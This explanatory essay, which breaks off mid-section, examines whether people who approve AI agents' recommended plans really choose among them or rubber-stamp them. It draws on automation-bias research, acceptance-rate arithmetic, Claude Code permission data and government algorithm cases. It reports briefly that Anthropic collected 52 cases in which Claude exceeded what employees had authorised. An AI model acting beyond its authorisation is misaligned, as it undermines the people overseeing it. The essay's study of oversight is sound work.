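# Measuring whether people choose or rubber-stamp AI-recommended plans

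## What choosing, approving and rubber-stamping mean

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents need permission from a person, the approver, before they carry out a plan. Often the agent presents several plans and marks one as recommended. Companies and lawmakers tend to count this approval step as human control over AI. Whether they are right depends on what the approver does. She may weigh the plans against each other, or she may only confirm the recommended one, and a record of her clicks looks the same either way.

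### Plans A, B and C

Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop asks a coding agent to move the customer records to a new database. The agent reads the code and returns three plans. Plan A closes the shop for one night and copies everything at once. Plan B copies the records in batches while the shop stays open, then switches over. Plan C writes every new record to both databases for two weeks before retiring the old one. The agent marks Plan B "recommended" and waits for an answer. The developer picks B, and may or may not have read the plans first.

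Existing products work roughly like this. Microsoft's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025), release notes for the code editor Visual Studio Code, introduced a Plan agent that drafts an implementation plan "that you approve first". Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) added a tool, which the Plan agent also uses, that lets the agent ask the developer multiple-choice questions with "recommended answers highlighted for quick decisions". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a similar arrangement in which the agent waits for an answer, each question has two to four options, and the application can add a box for a typed answer. These questions shape a plan, while the shop's developer picks among finished plans, but the decision has the same form. *Structured Input Showdown*, a blog post by jianliao that compares Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, found that each maker had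 invented its own format, so the screens differ and behaviour measured in one product may not carry over to another.

Design guidance steers people towards the recommended option. Apple's *Multiple options*, a page for developers whose apps offer predictions, advises them to list the most likely option first and, where it suits the app, to select it in advance, so that people can reach their goal "without reading through every option". *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) dates this advice to June 2019. Apple's examples are map routes, music suggestions and photo crops, where a poor pick does little harm and the person soon notices it. If the same advice were applied to a database move, the developer could skip reading the options when she probably ought to read them. Position, preselection and the mark are separate influences. In the shop example, only the mark favours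 B, since B is second in the list.

### Rubber-stamping as a counterfactual

Approving a plan means giving permission for it to run, and a click is enough. Choosing a plan means picking it because of what the plans contain and what the person wants, so different plans or different wants could have led her to pick differently. A person can approve a plan without choosing it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, worries that American policymakers who rely on mandatory human review "may confuse human presence with human judgment".

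Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation that you would also have approved if it had been wrong. Suppose plan B might have a flaw where the agent copies each record only once, so any address change a customer makes during the copying is lost. If the developer would have clicked on B whether or not the agent had dealt with this flaw, she rubber-stamped it, even if B was fine.

Whether someone is rubber-stamping depends on which wrong recommendation one imagines. The same developer might refuse a plan that deletes the old database before copying it and still approve the one that loses address changes. So rubber-stamping comes in degrees, and a claim about it needs to name the kind of error. A flaw may also leave no trace in anything the approver can see or look up in the time she has. Her decision would then be the same with or without the flaw, so by the definition even a diligent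 person is rubber-stamping. That seems the right result so long as the word describes the approval step and not the person's character, because the step gave no protection against that flaw.

Plan B either had the flaw or it didn't, so a single approval shows only how the approver responded in one of those cases. Telling whether she rubber-stamps therefore requires comparing two rates across many decisions: the catch rate, or the share of wrong recommendations she turns down, and the false alarm rate, or the share of good ones she turns down. Someone who rubber-stamps has the same rate for both. An approval step is a real check if the approver turns down bad recommendations much more often than good ones, so that outcomes improve.

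Agreement is different from rubber-stamping. The developer who works through the three plans and concludes that B is best agrees with the agent, and she would not have agreed if B had a flaw she could see. Trust is a belief about how likely the recommendation is to be right. People can trust an agent and still check its recommendation, or distrust it and approve anyway because a deadline is close. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests of coding agents. They found that how closely people looked depended on trust, but also on the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of what people did, but they are enough to show that low trust does not guarantee a careful look.

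### Four approvers

Four imaginary approvers put the definition under some strain.

Suppose a careful checker works with an AI system that happens to be always right. She reads every plan, tries it on a copy of the data, and approves them all. Her acceptance rate, the share of recommendations she accepts whether right or wrong, is 100%, the same as that of someone who clicks without looking. She is not rubber-stamping, because she would have turned down a flawed plan. It is harder to say whether her approval is a real check. It could stop a bad plan, but there has never been one to stop, so it has taken her time without improving any outcome. If everyone could be certain that the system would stay right, the company could stop having her check plans without losing anything. Without that certainty, her value is in catching a flawed plan that has not come up yet. Testers can measure this with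 a planted error, a recommendation they make wrong on purpose while blocking any harm.

A random rejecter turns down one plan in five whatever it contains, perhaps because she has heard that a reviewer who never refuses looks bad. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, she turns down on average 2 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 good ones. Of the 80 plans that go ahead, 8 are wrong, or 10%, the same share as before her review. Another approver turns down 8 of the 10 wrong plans and, by mistake, 5 of the 90 good ones. She lets 87 plans through, of which 2 are wrong, or about 2.3%. She accepts more plans than the random rejecter (87% against 80%), but only her review lowers the share of wrong plans. The random rejecter is rubber-stamping despite her refusals, because her chance of approving a plan does not depend on whether it is good.

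The delegator never looks at the plans, because audits of several hundred earlier ones found almost nothing wrong and she can easily undo a bad one. She would approve a flawed plan as readily as a sound one, so by the definition she is rubber-stamping, even though she has good reasons not to look. Those reasons support her earlier decision to delegate, which would have been different had the audits been bad. Only the audits check the plans, so it would be a mistake to count her approvals as a second safeguard. Her reasons can also go out of date, for example if the company replaces the model behind the agent and she keeps approving plans based on audits of the old system.

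The like-minded approver would have picked B without the mark, so the recommendation did not sway her. But the definition depends on whether she would still have picked B if it were flawed. If she picked B because she read the plans and saw that it handles address changes, she would have picked it without the mark and rejected it with the flaw. If she always goes for the option that keeps the shop open, she would have picked B in both cases, and she and the agent may simply share a blind spot. Conversely, an approver who cannot separate two sound plans may let the mark break the tie, yet refuse the marked plan whenever it has a fault. A test of how strongly the mark pulls people therefore measures influence, and only indirectly shows whether anyone would catch an error.

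### Catching errors and expressing preferences

An approver has to check facts and weigh tradeoffs, and the database move requires both. Plan B either loses address changes or it doesn't, regardless of who approves it. But whether one night of closure is worse than two weeks of paying for two databases depends on what matters to the shop. A shop whose customers sleep at night and one that sells round the clock could choose differently without either being wrong.

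Some existing guidance divides the work this way. Anthropic separates requests for permission to use a tool, for example to delete a file, from clarifying questions, which the agent asks when a task has several valid approaches. According to Zhao and Xu's summary, Google's handbook for AI designers recommends automating tasks when the people who do them can agree on the "correct" way, and helping people with tasks when they can't agree.

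Catching errors and expressing preferences need different measures. For errors, the tester knows which recommendations are wrong and can compute a catch rate and a false alarm rate. For preferences, there is no correct answer to check against. The tester has to find out what the approver wants, for instance by asking her before she sees which option is recommended, or by comparing people whose needs are known to differ, and then check whether the picks match what people want. The counterfactual still works if "wrong" means wrong for this person. Would the developer have approved B if A had suited her shop better? If every owner picks B whatever the shop is like, either B suits them all or their preferences are not affecting their picks.

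Scores are misleading when a test confuses people's preferences with their ability to catch errors. If a developer rejects a sound plan B because she would rather close for a night, a test that looks only for errors counts her rejection as a false alarm. Another developer may have a good reason to pick B, such as a shop that cannot close, and still miss the lost addresses.

A product can build in a similar confusion. One of the answers Anthropic describes for permission requests approves the action and stores a rule, so that matching requests skip the prompt next time. This treats an approval as a standing preference. Salerno and colleagues caution against reading repeated approvals this way, because people may be approving out of fatigue. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach, since a bare "no" could mean either.

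### Automation bias

The best-known cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system and connects it to people's loss of meaningful control over AI. The idea took shape in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to diagnose faults and recommend responses. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported some of this research, done at NASA's Ames Research Center. The researchers suspected that pilots were using the computers' cues as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence themselves. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt.

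Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with a simple flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers flew with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told the aided group that the computer was very reliable but could fail. When the computer gave no prompt about an event that the gauges showed, the aided group missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for the unaided group. When the computer gave a false prompt that the gauges contradicted, the error rate was about 65%.

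The aid improved accuracy overall. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports that, in a similar experiment, accuracy across all events was 88.67% with the aid and 83.68% without it. On the six events that the aid got wrong, accuracy was 65% with it and 97% without it. The aid itself was 88% reliable, so the people who used it were almost exactly as accurate as the aid alone. A company that looked only at the overall score would correctly see an improvement, but it would miss that the people had added almost nothing to the aid's performance.

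Students in a basic simulator are a weak stand-in for professionals, but professional pilots did no better in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers count against defending the shutdowns on the grounds that ignoring a real fire could be worse than losing an engine for nothing.

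The shop's developer is in some ways worse placed than the pilots, whose gauges contradicted the computer. She would have to dig through the code to find out that plan B copies each record once, and practice with a helpful agent may make her less likely to do so. Spatola writes that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that this reliance made people less able to spot even obvious errors, though his essay gives no figures.

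Rubber-stamping doesn't always come from automation bias. The delegator has reasons, the random rejecter isn't deferring to anyone, and a tired approver may click without believing that the agent is right. These people would be hard to tell apart by asking them. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. When some pilots described afterwards how they had decided, they also remembered cues that had never appeared. A developer who sincerely reports having looked over plan B could be making the same mistake.

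## Acceptance rates, rejection rates and review times

Products that ask for approval usually log the answers, so acceptance rates and review times are the first figures available about an approver, and collecting them takes no experiment. But a log seldom records whether a recommendation was right, and rubber-stamping depends on how the approver handles the wrong ones. Logs can still rule some things out.

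### What the arithmetic allows

Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of the right ones that the approver accepts, and *w* the share of the wrong ones that she accepts. Her acceptance rate *A* is then

A = q·a + (1 − q)·w

Suppose an approver accepts a share *a* of good plans and a share *w* of bad ones. Her catch rate is then 1 − *w* and her false alarm rate is 1 − *a*. If she rubber-stamps, *a* and *w* are equal. Only her overall acceptance rate, *A*, can be calculated from the log, and very different approvers can have the same *A*.

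Two approvers can have the same acceptance rate but differ widely in how many wrong plans they stop. Suppose 950 of 1,000 plans are right, so that *q* is 95%. One approver accepts 98% of the right plans (931) and 20% of the wrong ones (10), for a total of 941. Another accepts 94.1% of all plans regardless of quality, which is also 941, of which about 894 are right and 47 are wrong. The first approver rejects 40 wrong plans and 19 right ones, while the second rejects about 3 wrong plans and 56 right ones. About 1% of the plans the first approver accepts are wrong, compared with 5% for the second, which is the same share as with no approver.

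The rate does prove something when it is higher than *q*. Suppose an approver accepts 97% of the plans from an AI system that is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 plans she accepts 970, but only 950 are good, so at least 20 of the plans she accepted were bad. That is 40% of all the bad ones. In general, since *a* cannot be more than 1,

w ≥ (A − q) / (1 − q)

The 40% figure is a minimum, and it is exact only if the approver never refuses a good plan. For each good plan she refuses, she must have accepted one more bad plan to reach the same total of 970. If she refuses 2% of the good plans, she accepts 931 of them, so the other 39 plans she accepted were bad, which is 78% of all the bad plans.

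Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how acceptance rates relate to accuracy for decisions with two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a loan. If people accept more advice than the AI gets right, they must have accepted some wrong advice. If they accept as much as it gets right, or a little less, the acceptance rate is a very poor guide to the accuracy of their decisions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows 70% of its advice, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the final decisions could be correct. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, 58% are expected to be correct, which is worse than the 70% they would get right by following all the advice.

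In this model, people who can't tell good advice from bad do more damage the more they refuse. A manager who responds to a high acceptance rate by telling staff to refuse more often may therefore make decisions worse. An approval step differs from a loan decision in that refusing a bad plan doesn't produce a good one. The agent has to propose another, or the approver has to pick a different plan from the list.

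The minimum share of wrong advice that people must have accepted can be far below the share they actually accepted. Schoeffer and colleagues used figures from an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67.7% of the time, participants followed 85.9% of its advice, and 61.5% of their final decisions were correct. The first two figures imply that participants accepted at least 56% of the wrong advice. With the third, one can calculate that they actually accepted about 88% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, so they were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow wrong advice. But this calculation requires knowing which final decisions were correct, and companies rarely have that information for approvals.

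### Claude Code's permission prompts and plans

Anthropic has published acceptance rates for Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default has asked for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93% and attributes it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to make human approval look weak. Neither post gives the number of prompts behind its percentage.

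The August post takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the percentage can't show it without some idea of *q*, because the same rate is consistent with refusing too many commands or too few. The post acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, users who refuse 30 per thousand would be refusing at least 29 harmless ones, which is too many by that standard. But a command can be safe and still not be what the developer wants. If one in ten were unwanted in this broader sense, at least 70% of the unwanted commands would be getting through.

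The rise from 93% to 97% is no easier to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent's requests may have improved. If an approver always accepts 98% of right requests and 20% of wrong ones, her acceptance rate would rise from 93% to 97% if the agent's share of right requests rose from about 93.6% to 98.7%. The first post refers to Claude Opus 4.6 and the second to Claude Opus 5, so some improvement in the requests is plausible. Nothing published separates the two explanations.

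Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The product is the same and many of the users presumably are too, so the difference counts against the idea that people have stopped reading whatever Claude Code shows them. It would make sense for people to look harder at plans, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, while permission prompts interrupt work already under way and, according to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of them a day. It is also possible that people look equally hard at both, and that plans are wrong or unwanted far more often.

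A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, either. If 20 of every 100 plans have a serious flaw, the 39 rejected plans could include all 20 or none. A developer might reject a plan because it touches more files than she would like, because she forgot to mention a requirement, or because she changed her mind after seeing how much work it involved. Rejecting a plan for one of these reasons doesn't show that she would have noticed a flaw like plan B's lost address changes. Anthropic's more direct evidence about catching errors comes from an experiment elsewhere in the August post, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

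To test its automated check, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. They came from sessions where the employee had denied the action and from sessions where the problem was discovered only afterwards, which a log of refusals would have missed.

Both percentages also leave out every action that no longer triggers a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permissions. So the most permissive users and the most routine commands tend to drop out of the count. Users should be more likely than average to refuse the actions that still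 trigger a prompt, so if they refuse only 3% of those, they probably stop well under 3% of everything the agent does.

### Requests that change before anyone rules on them

Selection can also raise an acceptance rate and make a careful approver look like a rubber stamp. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government applications to spy on suspected foreign agents, rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012. When Edward Snowden leaked documents about government surveillance in 2013, critics cited that record as proof that the court approved whatever it received. The main defence of the court was that selection explained its high approval rate.

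Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, wrote to senators that the totals covered only final applications. The government first sends a draft, which the court's lawyers question. Many applications change as a result or are never submitted in final form, often because the government learns that the judge would reject them. The court then tracked changes for three months in the summer of 2013 and found that 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes after it raised questions or took action.

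I find the defence convincing as far as the arithmetic goes.

The 11 rejections do not show that the court rubber-stamped applications, because its questions could lead the government to rewrite or drop an application without a formal rejection. The changes to a quarter of matters also do not show that the court caught the important errors, since a judge can only question what an application contains. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, all of which the court had granted. Some of the problems were facts that the FBI knew and had left out, so the judges had little chance of spotting them. This single, politically prominent case does not show how often such failures happen, but it shows that a court can have extensive exchanges with the government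 about applications and still miss serious errors.

The same ambiguity affects the log of a coding agent. Suppose developers keep sending plans back until they get one they like, and reject 39% of the versions they see. The acceptance rate is then 61% if counted by version but 100% if counted by task, with an average of about 1.6 versions per task. A log is more informative if it keeps the first version, the later changes and who asked for them, and any proposals the agent withdrew.

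### Scores that officials rarely change

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a profiling system that looks, at first, like one of the clearest cases of rubber-stamping. Software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions, and about a third were put in a profile that gave them access to hardly any help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors, who could change the result, did so in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the figure at just under 1 in 100.

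Counsellors knew that they could change a profile, as 49.3% of them had done so at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58% rate of changes, because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is about one person. The extra effort and scrutiny involved in changing a profile seem to have discouraged them. They had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept it, and the software warned them that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions if a superior later questioned the decision.

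Staff accepted more than 99% of profiling results despite widespread dissatisfaction with the tool. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. The evaluation surveyed offices, however, while the acceptance rate describes individual decisions.

Counsellors still influenced the profiles, because they asked the questions and ticked the answers from a list the unemployed person could not see. One question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a counsellor who ticked "too much competition" when she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. A counsellor who steers the answers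 has no need to change the result, so the 0.58% understates how much people shaped the outcome. But steering the answers isn't the same as checking the tool's work. If a counsellor settles on a profile before the software produces one, she can steer it to a mistaken profile, which will be recorded as agreement.

Spanish police have a comparable system, VioGén, which scores the risk that a man will attack a partner or former partner again after she has reported him. The score affects how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports the same figure from officials, which could be a new count or the old one repeated.

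Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are delegating their agency to the system. It says in one place that the score stays unaltered 95% of the time and in another that 95% of officers chose not to alter it, but the first figure is a share of scores and the second a share of officers. In Poland more than 99% of profiles went unchanged, but only about half of the counsellors had never changed one. Finding out whether a few people do all the checking requires the rate for each approver as well as the overall rate.

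The Star reports that 14% of the women VioGén rated at low risk, and 8% of those it rated at negligible risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low. But we can't tell from these figures whether the 5% of scores that officers changed were the right ones to change. To find out, one would compare how often officers raised the scores of women who were in danger with how often they raised the scores of women who were not. Even this comparison is complicated because a higher score brings more protection, which may prevent the attack that would have proved the officer right.

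The table below applies the floor from earlier to the acceptance rates in these cases. Each cell gives the smallest share of wrong recommendations that people must have accepted, under one of three assumptions about how often the system is right.

| Share of recommendations that are right | 95% accepted (VioGén) | 97% accepted (Claude Code prompts) | 99.42% accepted (Polish profiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
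| 90% | 50% | 70% | 94% |
| 95% | 0% | 40% | 88% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The Polish figure is strong evidence of rubber-stamping unless the profiles were almost always right, which few of the people working with them seem to have believed. The VioGén figure is strong evidence if the scores are right 90% of the time, but no evidence if they are right 95% of the time. For both systems, it is also debatable what counts as "right", since there is no established correct answer to check a risk score or a profile of someone's job prospects against.

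### How long the approver took

Review time can sometimes show that a person accepted a plan without reading it all, which the acceptance rate alone can't do. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 600-word plan takes about two and a half minutes to read. If the shop's developer approves plan B eight seconds after it appears, she has had time to read only about thirty words of it, too few to check how the agent handles address changes.

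A March 2023 ProPublica investigation found an extreme case at Cigna, an American health insurer. Software flagged claims where the treatment was not on the company's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Few of these reviews could have been careful, because spending two minutes on each of 1% of the claims would have used all 100 hours.

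Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine claims and took place after patients had received their treatment. The review times show that the doctors' signatures added no medical judgment for nearly all of these claims, so a company that relied on the signatures as a safeguard would be relying on the rule alone. The denials may still have been correct, since a doctor who read the file would reach the same answer as a fixed rule that decided correctly.

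Short review times also give a second upper limit on the catch rate, which can be calculated without knowing how often the AI is right. Suppose an approver accepts 70% of all plans too fast to have read them. If flawed plans are as likely as sound ones to be accepted this way, at least 70% of the flawed ones go through, and her catch rate is at most 30%. The assumption fails if a flaw is obvious from the title, or if she is good at deciding what to read. For example, a developer who skims the titles and reads only the plans that touch customer data may catch most of the serious flaws. The limit is more believable for flaws buried in the details, as plan B's missing address changes would be.

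The minimum review time has to depend on the length of what the approver sees and on when she first saw it. Some agents display a plan while they are still writing it, so a developer may have finished reading before the approval button appears. She may also have discussed the plan with the agent beforehand. A one-line command takes a second or two to read, so approving one in two seconds is not suspicious.

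Long review times prove much less than short ones, because the developer may have gone to lunch or opened the plan and then answered an email. Averages are especially misleading because one long time can hide many short ones. If she approves nine plans in three seconds each and leaves the tenth open for half an hour, her average is about three minutes. The full distribution would show the nine quick approvals. Checking whether her review time increases with the length of the plan also helps, because someone who reads should take longer over a thousand words than over a hundred.

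Even when all the logged time was spent on the task, the assessment may have been superficial. In Poland, the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions directly.

### Opened details, edits and written reasons

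Other log data work in a similar way. If the step that copies each record only once appears only in the expanded details of plan B, and the developer never opens them, she couldn't have caught the flaw by reading the plan. If she does open them, she may still scroll past that step. A product that requires people to open the details before approving will record more openings, but each one will be weaker evidence that the person read them.

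Edits are better evidence of attention, since it is hard to change part of a plan without reading that part. But an edit can be trivial, such as renaming a file, and the acceptance rate depends on how the log counts edited plans. Suppose an approver faces 50 wrong plans, rejects 10, fixes 30 and approves the remaining 10 unchanged. If the log counts the fixed plans as accepted, she appears to have let through 80% of the wrong plans, when only 20% went ahead with their flaws. Evaluators should therefore count plans accepted unchanged separately from plans accepted after edits, and check whether the edits fixed anything.

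A written reason is useful if it refers to something specific to the plan, for instance that B loses changes customers make during the copying. "Looks good" could apply to any plan. Even a specific reason may be made up afterwards, as with the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared. Polish counsellors had to give reasons only when they disagreed, which made accepting easier. Requiring a reason for both answers would remove that imbalance, although people with 234 cases each would probably start pasting the same sentence.

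*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) proposes using logs of human review to determine how a bank may describe its agents. It defines five tiers of autonomy. In T2, the agent carries out a multi-step task and a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task itself and asks for help when it is unsure. A deployment qualifies as T2 only if its log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit and sometimes reject. If they accept by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, even if the software is set up to require approval for everything.

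A bank can't claim human control on the basis of a setting alone, so it should bear the burden of proof. The indicators that Hsu and colleagues list are the distribution of approval times, the rates of edits and rejections, and whether the screen names the specific resource that an action will affect. The last indicator measures the screen rather than the approver, but what the screen shows limits what she can catch. A request to "clean up old data" gives her much less information than one that names the live customer database.

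The draft says only that these indicators "may be important to consider", which is wise, because reviewers could meet a fixed pass mark without any real checking. Reviewers who know that their bank needs some rejections can supply them. A reviewer who rejected one plan in five at random would look engaged on this measure. A careful reviewer whose AI system was always right would have no rejections and perhaps no edits, so only her review times would suggest that she was checking. Partly for this reason, Hsu and colleagues pair the log with tests that deliberately give reviewers wrong proposals.

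## How often people switch to the recommended plan

A log can't show whether the shop's developer already preferred plan B or picked it because it was marked as recommended, so researchers ask people to choose twice.

### Choosing before and after

In the two-step design, a person first decides alone, then sees the recommendation and decides again. In the shop example, the agent would show plans A, B and C in random order without marking the one it recommends. After the developer picks a plan, the agent would tell her that it recommends B. If she switches from A to B, the recommendation probably influenced her. If she had already picked B, her final choice would not show whether the recommendation had any effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the general rule that when the first choice and the advice match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply agreed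 with it.

Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from other people, with a "judge" who decides and an "advisor" who makes suggestions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers applied it to AI advice in a wave of studies that began around 2020, and lists the measures they took from it.

The switching rate is the share of first choices differing from the recommendation that people change to match it after seeing it. The agreement rate is the share of all final choices that match the recommendation. When people pick among marked plans, the agreement rate is the same as the acceptance rate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call switching the stricter measure of trust because it takes a deliberate act, while agreement includes people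 who already had the same answer.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the recommended figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommended estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the developer expects the copying to take 10 hours, the agent estimates 4, and she revises her estimate to 7. She has moved 3 hours out of a possible 6, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her original estimate, and 1 means she adopted the agent's. The measure suits estimates of cost or duration better than a choice of plan, since there is no point halfway between plan A and plan B.

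None of these measures accounts for whether the recommendation was right. In *Why not both?* (2023), people predicted whether a figure was above or below 100K with help from a model. Participants who knew that the model was fairly poor at "above" predictions switched to them 41% of the time, compared with 57% in another condition. When they switched, they were right 80% of the time. So a low switching rate can come from people who choose well when to switch, and a high rate may be sensible when the advice is much better than people's own judgment.

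### Two hundred decisions

Suppose an approver makes 200 decisions in the two-step design, and the testers know the right answer to each.

| First choice | Recommendation | Decisions | Switched | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 100 | – | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same option | 20 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 57 | 153 |

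She initially disagreed with the AI on 80 decisions and switched to its plan on 57 of them, a switching rate of 71%. Her agreement rate is higher, at 88.5%, because it also includes the 120 decisions on which she and the AI agreed from the start. Dividing the 57 switches by all 200 decisions would give 28.5%, so a switching rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Two further measures separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's recommendation when she was wrong and the AI was right. In this example, she did so in 45 of 60 cases, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept her first choice when she was right and the AI was wrong. She did so in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%.

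Either figure alone can mislead. Someone who never switches has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and someone who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 100%, though neither is judging the recommendations. Comparing how often the approver switches to right and wrong recommendations shows whether she can tell them apart. She switched to 75% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, which shows some judgment, though not much.

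Her final accuracy is 153 out of 200, or 76.5%. That is above the 60% she scored alone but below the 80% the AI would have scored without her. She turned down 23 recommendations, of which 15 were right and 8 were wrong.

Relative self-reliance also makes her look like a better safeguard than she is. She turned down 8 of the AI's 40 wrong recommendations, so her catch rate is 20%, half of her relative self-reliance. The two differ because relative self-reliance leaves out the 20 decisions in which the AI recommended the same mistake she had already made. In an approval step, those plans would run. She also turned down 15 of the 160 right recommendations, a false alarm rate of about 9%, so she turns down wrong recommendations about twice as often as right ones.

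With three or more options, the person and the AI can also be wrong in different ways. If the developer first picks A, the agent recommends B, and only C is sound, switching to B replaces one error with another. This raises her switching rate but affects neither of the relative measures. She might also switch to C after seeing the recommendation, perhaps because it made her reread the plans. Testers need to count such cases separately.

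### What a high score can hide

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defined the two relative measures and tested them with 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and judged again. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted in the review.

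Without highlighting, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong (relative AI reliance). They kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure to mean that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. That seems too generous, because people switched about as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), and kept most of their answers either way. Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

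With highlighting, people switched to about 39% of the right verdicts and 31% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. This looks more like judgment, although the gap between the switching rates is small and the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Their accuracy was still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Other experiments with explanations show why the measures should be reported together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-sorting experiment with 126 people, explanations shown with confidence scores led people to reject more wrong advice but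 accept less correct advice. Either pattern could arise if people only became more or less willing to switch overall. An evaluator who reported only the measure that improved could present either result as a success.

The overall score can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people responded appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain came from people following more of the right advice.

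### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers don't agree on which of these cases to count. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) selected, from 729 search results, 22 peer-reviewed studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI appropriately. They sorted the studies into three views.

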